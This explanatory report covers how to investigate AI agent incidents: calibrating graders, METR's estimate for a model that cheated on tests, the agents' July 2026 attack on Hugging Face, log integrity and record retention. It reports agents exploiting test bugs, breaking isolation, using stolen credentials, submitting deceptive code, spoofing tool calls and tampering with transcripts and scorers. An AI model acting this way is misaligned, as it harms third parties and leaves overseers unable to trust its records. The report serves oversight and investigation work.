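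A grader needs to be checked again each time it changes. Dubois and colleagues want researchers to revalidate the whole setup after a change of model, because a different model may interpret the same rubric differently. The developer can keep a fixed set of labelled runs and regrade them whenever the grader's model, prompt or threshold changes. If the developer calls a hosted grader through an alias, it should also regrade them on a schedule.

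### How the scoring rule changed METR's estimate

Even when a grader makes no mistakes, evaluators must still decide what to do with the runs it flags. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this decision in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

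| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

All three rows use the same data. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year.

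The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so verdicts on a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

The detector's errors also affect the estimate. If METR failed to notice a cheating run, either of the first two rules would count it as an honest success and push the estimate up. Only the last figure doesn't depend on detection, because it counts cheating runs as successes.

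METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Publishing all three figures was the right decision, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known how much it depended on the rule. The same choice arises in an incident report if, for example, the agent deletes a backup and then restores it. The report should state whether that counts as a deletion and how the other choice would change the rate.

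### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, over six days at OpenAI. They couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

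The analysis agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early version of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without much more context. They expect that other errors remain.

Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, but the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first account may have overstated the problem. Two copies of one model can agree on the same mistake, so a second opinion is more useful if it comes from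 a person or a different model.

The automated searches missed real cases and flagged false ones. Some agents had learned to spoof tool calls, making the transcript show one command while a different one ran. A search for this found 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, so METR treats 96 as a minimum. Another search looked for automatic messages that agents had set up to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. It found 351, most of which METR expects to be false positives.

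The strictness of the rubric also made a large difference, so the reported rates are hard to interpret without it. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other forms of tampering with the scorer, put the share at around 50%.

The classifier couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories in its charts. This lost some detail, but a broad label that the classifier applies correctly is more useful than two narrow ones that it mixes up.

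GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. They still considered its help essential, because people could not have analysed so much data in the time available. They also thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The investigation therefore supports using AI analysts to find passages worth reading, but not accepting their counts without checking them.

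### Calibrating a reconstructed clock

The transcripts in that investigation had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that each message took equally long.

To test this, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test included few of the long gaps where errors are largest. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions. Times the agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes.

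An error of 12 seconds hardly matters on an hourly activity chart, but it would hide the order of events in a case like the nine-second PocketOS deletion. A report with reconstructed times should mark them as estimates and give the typical and worst errors. For an ordinary log, it is usually enough to compare each machine's clock with a reference and record the difference.

### When there are too few known cases

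A developer may object that a monitor can't be calibrated for very rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs, someone would have to read about 60,000 randomly sampled runs to find 60 examples.

The objection is right about random sampling, but the developer can get examples in other ways. It can replay the original run from just before the deletion. If 5% of replays delete the backup, 1,200 replays will produce about 60 examples. It can also create cases by setting up projects that give the agent a reason to delete something, or by editing a deletion into a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic cases for rare grades, or using a broad scanner to find likely candidates for a person to label.

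The developer can also have people check every flag, which avoids the hardest part of the correction, estimating the monitor's specificity. Kirgis and colleagues give a coding agent deleting a database as an example of a rare event for which people can easily tell true alarms from false ones, so the main concern is what the monitor misses. In the worked example, people would read 1,089 flagged runs and confirm 90 deletions. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 deletions. If the monitor had caught 54 of 60 planted cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%, which puts the true number of deletions between roughly 94 and 113. Without the checks, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity could double the estimate.

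These replies don't help with forms of the behaviour that nobody has imagined. Planted cases test the monitor only on behaviour the developer thought to plant. Random checks of unflagged runs could reveal something new, but they would probably miss all ten deletions that the monitor missed. An independent record, such as the storage system's log, can reveal missed deletions. Behaviour such as deception may leave no such record, in which case the developer should report the confirmed cases as a minimum count, as METR did with spoofed tool calls.

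Kirgis and colleagues consider the related objection that if models grade other models' logs, someone still has to evaluate the grader. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is convincing for a refusal or a deleted folder, but less so for the spoofed tool calls, which happened in complicated background processes that were hard for the classifiers to interpret. The only way to know whether a particular behaviour is easy to recognise is to test the grader on it.

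### What to attach to each label

If a developer records only "unrequested deletion: yes", nobody can correct the label later, because nobody will know which instrument produced it. They should attach enough information for someone else to judge the label and, if necessary, regrade the run.

| Field | Example for the deleted backup folder |
|---|---|
| Grader version | Exact model snapshot and software version |
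| Prompt and rubric | Version 4, with a hash linked to the full text |
| Material graded | Whole transcript and the storage system's log |
| Threshold | Flags scores of 0.70 or more; this run scored 0.93 |
| Measured error rates | Caught 54 of 60 planted cases; wrongly flagged 400 of 40,000 clean runs |
| Scope of those rates | Date of the check, and the agent's model and build |
| Human review | Two reviewers, neither shown the score; both answered yes |
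| Reviewer confidence | High for both |

The error rates should appear as counts, like the rates from replays. The score is worth keeping along with the verdict because, if the developer later raises the threshold to 0.80, it can apply the new threshold to old runs without grading them again. The old and new rates then stay comparable.

Reviewer confidence helps investigators decide which labels to check first, but it can't replace measured error rates, because a person or a model can be confidently wrong. If reviewers disagree, the record should keep each answer as well as the final decision. Investigators may later find that the disputed runs share a feature, such as an ambiguous request.

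## How can investigators check that the record is complete and unaltered?

Even a well-calibrated grader can give the wrong answer if the transcript is incomplete or altered. In the case of the deleted backup folder, the scaffold may have crashed and failed to log an important call. Someone, possibly the agent, may have edited the log afterwards. Or the developer may have sent the investigator only the sessions it considered relevant, and left out an earlier one in which the customer asked the agent to clear out old backups.

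A record can be incomplete, altered or badly selected, and each problem needs a different check. Evidence that nobody has altered a file doesn't show that it contains everything. Complete, unaltered transcripts can also mislead if someone chose them badly.

### What the Hugging Face investigators received

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

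Two of the three researchers who investigated the attack came from METR, and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's account describes in unusual detail what was missing from their data. The final analysis used about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the improvised message board. The entries, most of which were fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

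The agents had built the board inside a cache, a store of temporary copies, which held about 20 million entries. The agents usually began their messages with "zz", so the investigators analysed only entries that started that way. They checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these didn't look like intentional communication.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts in stages.

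| | Early set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Late July | Mid-August |
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196, some of them also in the early set |
| How OpenAI chose them | Search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities used | Search for the board's address followed by "zz", in the two models' transcripts from 7 to 13 July |
| Estimated coverage | About 30% of activity related to the attack | With the early set, a bit over 90% of activity on the board |

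A search for signs of an intrusion finds only the signs the searcher thought to look for. The later search was much simpler, so anyone with access to the same data could repeat it. It was also certain to include agents that had used the board without joining the attack, which investigators need for comparison.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent sends an investigator 50 runs that ended in a deleted backup, and 45 of the projects contain a file called notes.txt. If 90% of all projects contain that file, its presence in these 45 is no reason to suspect it. The investigator could learn this only from a set of runs chosen without regard to their outcome.

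The larger set changed how the investigators understood the attack. On their third visit, they learned that a term used throughout the messages was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They had thought it referred to a phase of a project.

### Tracing messages to estimate what was missing

Investigators cannot tell how many transcripts are missing by reading only the ones they received. METR therefore checked the transcripts against the message board. It drew messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, the analysts should find that action for every message.

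The first test used the early set. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysts found authors for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found authors for six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to their authors. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the early set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

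The difference between three and six shows that a poor search makes the record look less complete than it is, so investigators should search again for any message they fail to trace.

METR repeated the test on all 1,300 transcripts with a new sample of 100 messages. The analysts found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author, but not the action, for six more. They couldn't find an author for the last one. (The categories in METR's breakdown add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice.)

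Some of the six partly traced messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended, which suggests that those transcripts stopped too early. Two of the six came from an agent whose container had reset, returning the agent's memory and transcript to an earlier state. The agent later found its own messages on the board and noted in its chain of thought that it didn't remember sending them.

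METR concluded that agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. With 100 messages, the exact 95% interval for the share with a known author is 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%". The interval for the share with a known action is 86% to 97%. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the second estimate.

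The test also can't detect everything that might be missing. Agents that posted often were more likely to be in the sample, and the sample could not include agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting, messages that somebody had deleted, or messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this part of the cache held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the same software, and METR's searches suggested that agents had sent only a small minority of relevant messages by other routes.

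A developer can use the same method on ordinary incidents. For example, it can pick 100 deletions at random from the storage system's log and look for each one in the agents' transcripts. If seven are missing, the developer knows its transcripts have gaps and can check whether the missing deletions share a server or software version.

### Falsified entries and missing times

The falsified entries described earlier appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler falsification.

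Agents also edited log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts METR received, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism.

The integrity of the message board is harder to establish. Investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none of the attempts that they found succeeded. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those last days. It thought significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but it couldn't rule them out.

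The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. METR's estimates, described earlier, agreed well with the 20 exact times OpenAI supplied.

Twenty checks are enough to show that a method usually works, but not to find rare errors. If 5% of the estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about 36% of the time. One estimate looked wrong because it placed a falsified entry before the board existed. METR suspects that the estimated time was far off, that the transcript was out of order, or that the entry wasn't falsified. An exact time for each action would have made it much easier to tell which explanation was right.

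### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't replay those agents' runs.

This made it harder to establish causes. Roughly 30% to 40% of the programs in the evaluation were impossible to break into by the required method, and METR thinks this led agents to look for ways to cheat. The transcripts support this explanation, but the best test would have been to give the same model a solvable task and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and might behave quite differently.

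Shutting down a model that had just broken into another company was a reasonable precaution. According to its technical report, OpenAI moved the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) to restricted storage, so replays may still be possible in a secure environment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

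### Objections to the terms of access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, supplied all the data, and could redact non-public information from the published account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

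This left a gap of more than a week, as METR saw no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July and only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new system on 6 July had erased the board, and that the investigators were not missing any critical steps. But OpenAI's technical report states that the company preserved the old system's storage on 5 July, so some of the messages may still exist. The report's list of events during the gap includes agents gaining administrator access and running their own code on the system. Investigators need to know whether missing data is gone or just wasn't given to them, because they can still ask for data that exists.

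Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the investigators had only two days on site at first, and six in total, and had to rely on AI analysts, whose mistakes an earlier section described. It mainly criticises later agreements, from November 2026, that let OpenAI approve much of what four outside assessors can see. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what is being investigated. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

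The investigators at METR were more positive, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. They stand by their conclusions and report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

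METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, so readers have good reason to be cautious about the parts nobody outside the company could check. The coverage test is more convincing because its result could have embarrassed OpenAI. It initially did, by showing that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of records. But the test couldn't cover events outside the agreed scope, such as the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

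### Hugging Face's separate record

Hugging Face had logs of the same attack and began investigating without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish.

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. It had also found the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Together, the three matches made a connection very likely, though any one of them might have been a coincidence.

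According to an excerpt quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
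| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The count and the rate of messages on the agents' board both peak on 11 July. The end dates also match, because METR's transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. So neither record is likely to be missing the main part of the attack. But the two totals measure different things, and matching peaks don't show that the records agree on individual actions.

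The records are also not fully independent. Hugging Face matched the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox with logs from its own platform. The agents may have been able to alter the sandbox logs, so the platform logs are better evidence. The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

Investigators could run a stronger check by drawing a random sample of entries from Hugging Face's platform logs and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Unlike METR's test, this could reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting a message.

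### Protecting the log while the system runs

The most important protection is to capture the log outside the system it describes. The agent should have no password, network route or file permission that lets it change the log. OpenAI's transcripts survived the agents' edits to their local files because the company kept the transcripts elsewhere. However, the falsified entries show that a well-protected recorder can still receive false information, so investigators still need the storage provider's own log in the backup folder case.

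Append-only storage lets a program add entries but not change or remove old ones. This protects against tampering and against accidents, such as an agent deleting its log to free up space. The protection is much weaker if an administrator can turn it off, and agents sometimes gain administrator rights, as they did in July. The developer should therefore send a copy of the log to a separate account with different administrators.

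A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable. Each entry gets a hash that a program calculates from the entry's text and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A much simpler rule shows how the chain works. The code starts at zero. For each deletion, the rule multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number of files deleted and keeps the last two digits. If someone later changes the second entry from 412 files to 2, recalculating the codes gives a different result for that entry and every entry after it.

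| Entry | Files deleted | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 03 | 03 |
| 2 | 412, changed to 2 | 33 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 36 | 66 |

The third code changes even though nobody touched the third entry, so an investigator who has the original final code can tell that something earlier has changed. This toy rule is easy to defeat, because changing 412 to 512 also gives 33. With SHA-256, finding a substitute that gives the same hash isn't feasible.

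Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the developer should regularly send the latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as the customer or an auditor. If it sends one every hour, only entries from the past hour can be changed secretly.

Even then, a hash chain does not prove that:

- the entries were true when the software wrote them, because a falsified tool result gets a valid hash too
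- the software captured every event, because an event that never entered the log leaves no break in the chain
- the log still has its last entries, unless an outsider holds a hash from after the cut
- the investigator received every log

The early set of Hugging Face transcripts lacked about 70% of the activity related to the attack, and a perfect hash chain for every transcript would not have changed that.

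### Making gaps and choices visible

Companies should synchronise their clocks to a common reference so that investigators can compare logs from different companies. Entries also need sequence numbers, because two calls made close together may get the same timestamp. A jump from 214 to 216 also shows that an entry is missing.

Logs should mark gaps explicitly. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. When a container resets, the log should keep the old entries and add one that gives the time of the reset, its cause and the point the agent returned to. The recorder can also write a short entry every minute, even when the agent does nothing, so investigators can tell an idle agent from a broken recorder.

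Published reports also need to show where evidence has been paraphrased, redacted or left unconfirmed. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers can therefore tell which words came from the agents. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that allow Apollo Research, one of the November assessors, to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and to state when OpenAI has declined to confirm something that employees told Apollo.

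A custody record lists everyone who has held or copied the evidence. For each copy, it should give the hash, the source, the method, the time and the person who made it. For each handover, it should name the recipient. It should also list everyone, including any agents, who could have changed the original between the incident and the first copy. This is especially important during an emergency, when staff may destroy evidence while trying to stop the damage. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI copied the message board on the same day, and a custody record would show whether it made the copy before or after those changes.

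Finally, whoever supplies the files should state how they selected them. The statement should give the exact search, the dates and systems it covered, the number of matches, the number of files withheld and why they were withheld. For the deleted backup folder, it might read: "We searched the main transcript store for all of this customer's sessions from 1 to 14 June. We found 212 and supplied 209. We withheld three because they contain another company's files. We did not search the separate store that holds sub-agents' transcripts." An investigator would then know to ask for those transcripts before concluding that nobody told the agent to delete the backup.

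## What must be kept, for how long, and who may see it?

The developer in the backup case could supply 209 sessions only because it had kept them. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days and the customer had noticed the missing folder after 60, a search would have found nothing. Safety rules set minimum periods for keeping such records, while privacy law and many customers' contracts give companies reasons to delete them early.

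### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for the logs: detecting risks and major changes to the system, helping its provider monitor it after release, and helping its deployer monitor it in use. The law lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

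Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Each must keep only the logs it controls, which may be only part of the record, so an investigator may need logs from both. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has to report an incident once it establishes that its system probably played a part. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is sensible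 because finding a cause can easily take longer than 15 days.

The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The rule doesn't require their permission, and Article 73 doesn't explicitly require the provider to keep a copy of the original system. If the developer in the backup case told the authorities and then erased build 121, it might satisfy the notice requirement, but nobody could replay the run on that build.

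The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

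Even then, these rules won't cover most coding agents, because general software development isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules probably wouldn't have applied to the deletions at PocketOS and Replit.

### Incident reports for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, sets out what a report should contain.

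Signatories agree to report the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and their own response. They also agree to provide a root cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures.

The deadlines match those in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to send a final version. It keeps the documentation for at least five years.

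The code comes closer than any of the other schemes to requiring an explanation of why a model behaved as it did. But a root cause analysis can describe the inputs without including them. If a provider wrote that "the agent misread the contents of the project", an official could not check whether notes.txt had contained an instruction to delete the backup.

### Two logging standards

Companies that want more detail than Article 12 provides will probably turn to two standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. EN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and covers logging among other topics. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standards add a mapping to the Act, which creates a presumption of conformity. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements unless someone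 shows otherwise.

According to VDE, the December 2025 draft of the international standard has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. When something fails, the log should contain the error code, message, severity and context, followed by any retries, fallbacks, warnings to users and recovery steps. It should also contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format.

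This works well for failures that produce an error. But in the invented run, both deletions succeeded and no component reported a fault. A system that logged errors in detail and routine activity briefly could record every retry of a failed download and almost nothing about the deleted backup. VDE's summary doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or sampling settings, although a provider could choose to log them as part of routine operation.

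The draft of EN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. It includes requirements for choosing events through risk management, for monitoring by providers and deployers, and for the instructions that come with the system. Recording both kinds of change would help investigators tell whether the system's configuration or its surroundings had changed.

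Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that the international one had reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment on it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) gives 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 as the voting period for the earlier draft of the international standard and warns that its contents could change. In mid-November 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gave ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 date but still listed its European version as a final draft.

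### Short reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similarly short report within 72 hours.

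Most unexpected behaviour wouldn't reach California's threshold. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face met the deception criterion, but the deleted backup clearly wouldn't meet any part of the definition.

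A short first report is reasonable. Drug regulators also accept a report with four elements, but they expect the company to look for more information. California allows a developer to amend its report when it learns something new, but does not require it to. The state may therefore know that an incident happened but never receive the data needed to explain it.

The OECD's common reporting framework has many more fields, but it is voluntary, and the fields that would help most with causes are optional.

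### Comparing the schemes with the six needs

In this table, "No" means that the scheme does not specifically ask for the information. A company may still include it.

| Scheme | Transcript | Configuration | Baseline | Repetitions | Calibration | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Partly: relevant events | Partly: technical documentation | Partly: monitoring after release | No | No | Partly: notice before altering the system |
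| General-purpose AI code | Partly: description of inputs and outputs | Partly: model and failed safeguards | Partly: patterns and near misses | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970, draft | Partly: events and errors | Partly: component identifiers | No | No | No | Partly: access controls and backups |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Almost nothing | No | No | No | No |
| OECD framework | No | Optional: name and version | No | Optional: steps to reproduce | No | No |

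No scheme covers how many times anyone repeated the run, how often the behaviour appeared, or how often the grader makes mistakes. A company could comply with every scheme and still leave the authorities unable to tell a serving fault from a rare sampling outcome. The schemes also don't cover how the company selected its evidence, which was the main problem with the first transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

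Authorities can get evidence beyond incident reports. For example, Article 21 of the AI Act lets them request the logs of high-risk systems. But they can only obtain logs that still exist, and they need to know enough about the incident to ask for the right ones.

### Why companies delete their logs

An agent's transcript can contain sensitive data. A coding agent may open a file of passwords or a spreadsheet of patient data, and an email assistant reads messages from people who never agreed to use it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A developer can keep logs to investigate incidents, but it has to justify why it keeps them and for how long. The possibility that logs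 might be useful someday is a poor justification for keeping all of them indefinitely.

The logs may also contain trade secrets. A system prompt or scaffold can reveal how a product works, and a customer's source code may be its most valuable asset. Privacy law doesn't resolve this, because a log with no personal data can still be very useful to a competitor.

Text logs usually cost less to store than copies of files. Suppose an agent handles a million runs a month, each run adds 200,000 tokens to the log, and the developer keeps the logs for six months. At about four bytes per token, the logs take up 4.8 terabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the developer pays about $96 a month. Keeping a 500-megabyte copy of the customer's project from every run for the same six months would cost $60,000 a month. The developer could cut that cost by saving only the files the agent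 changed, or by copying projects only when the agent has permission to delete something.

Customers with very sensitive data may have a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. The customer then has to keep the text, or neither company can replay the run. If the contract allows it, the provider can still keep the configuration, the response identifier and a hash of the text. After an incident, the two companies can match their records by the identifier and use the hash to confirm that the text is the same.

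Without a special contract, the period depends on the product. In 2025, these were some of the main providers' published terms:

| Service | Period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring |
| Claude consumer accounts | Five years if the user allows training on the conversation; otherwise 30 days after deletion |
| Claude conversations flagged for breaking usage rules | Up to two years |

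Providers change these terms, and business contracts often differ, so a deployer should check its own agreement. It should also keep its own logs if it needs them for longer.

A provider can stop routine deletion when it has to. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to preserve new logs ended that September. A freeze on deletion after an AI incident should be much narrower than this order, which covered conversations unrelated to any particular fault.

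### How long is long enough

How long to keep records depends on how long incidents take to discover. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that this search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January.

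Even if that incident happened on the last day of January, more than six months had passed by August. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the legal minimum for high-risk systems allowed could have lost the transcript before it knew there was anything to investigate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents moved through several systems over two months before reaching Hugging Face. Logs kept for 30 days would have covered only the last part of that activity.

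A developer can estimate what a shorter period would cost. Suppose delays in discovering incidents follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share of incidents discovered after the logs have gone is

share lost = e^(−T ÷ m)

where T is the retention period and m is the average delay. With an average delay of 60 days, deleting logs after 30 days would lose the evidence for 61% of incidents. Keeping them for 180 days would reduce that to 5%.

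The average is probably too low, because companies often find old incidents by searching stored transcripts and can't find the ones whose transcripts they have deleted. A company that keeps logs for 30 days will rarely find an incident that is 90 days old, and may wrongly conclude that 30 days is enough.

Six months is a reasonable minimum for keeping logs from agents that can delete files, spend money or reach outside systems, with a longer period where a serious problem could stay hidden. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours doesn't need its logs kept that long. Configuration records and session counts can be kept for years.

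### What redaction and hashing destroy

A developer may want to remove sensitive text before storing or sharing a log. Each removal method prevents a different kind of analysis. Suppose the developer wants to hide the folder name "backup" in the invented transcript.

| Treatment | Meaning | Links between entries | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Kept | Kept | Possible |
| Blacked out | Lost | Lost | Not under the original conditions |
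| Same placeholder each time, such as "folder 2" | Mostly lost | Kept | Possible, but with a changed input |
| Hash made with the same secret key each time | Lost | Kept | Needs the original |
| Hash made with a new random string each time | Lost | Lost | Needs the original |

Blacking out the folder's name would hide the most important fact in the transcript, because the agent mistakenly treated a backup as temporary. A placeholder such as "folder 2" would still show that the storage system deleted the same folder that the model's tool call named. But replaying the run with the placeholder would give the agent a different input, and it might well behave differently.

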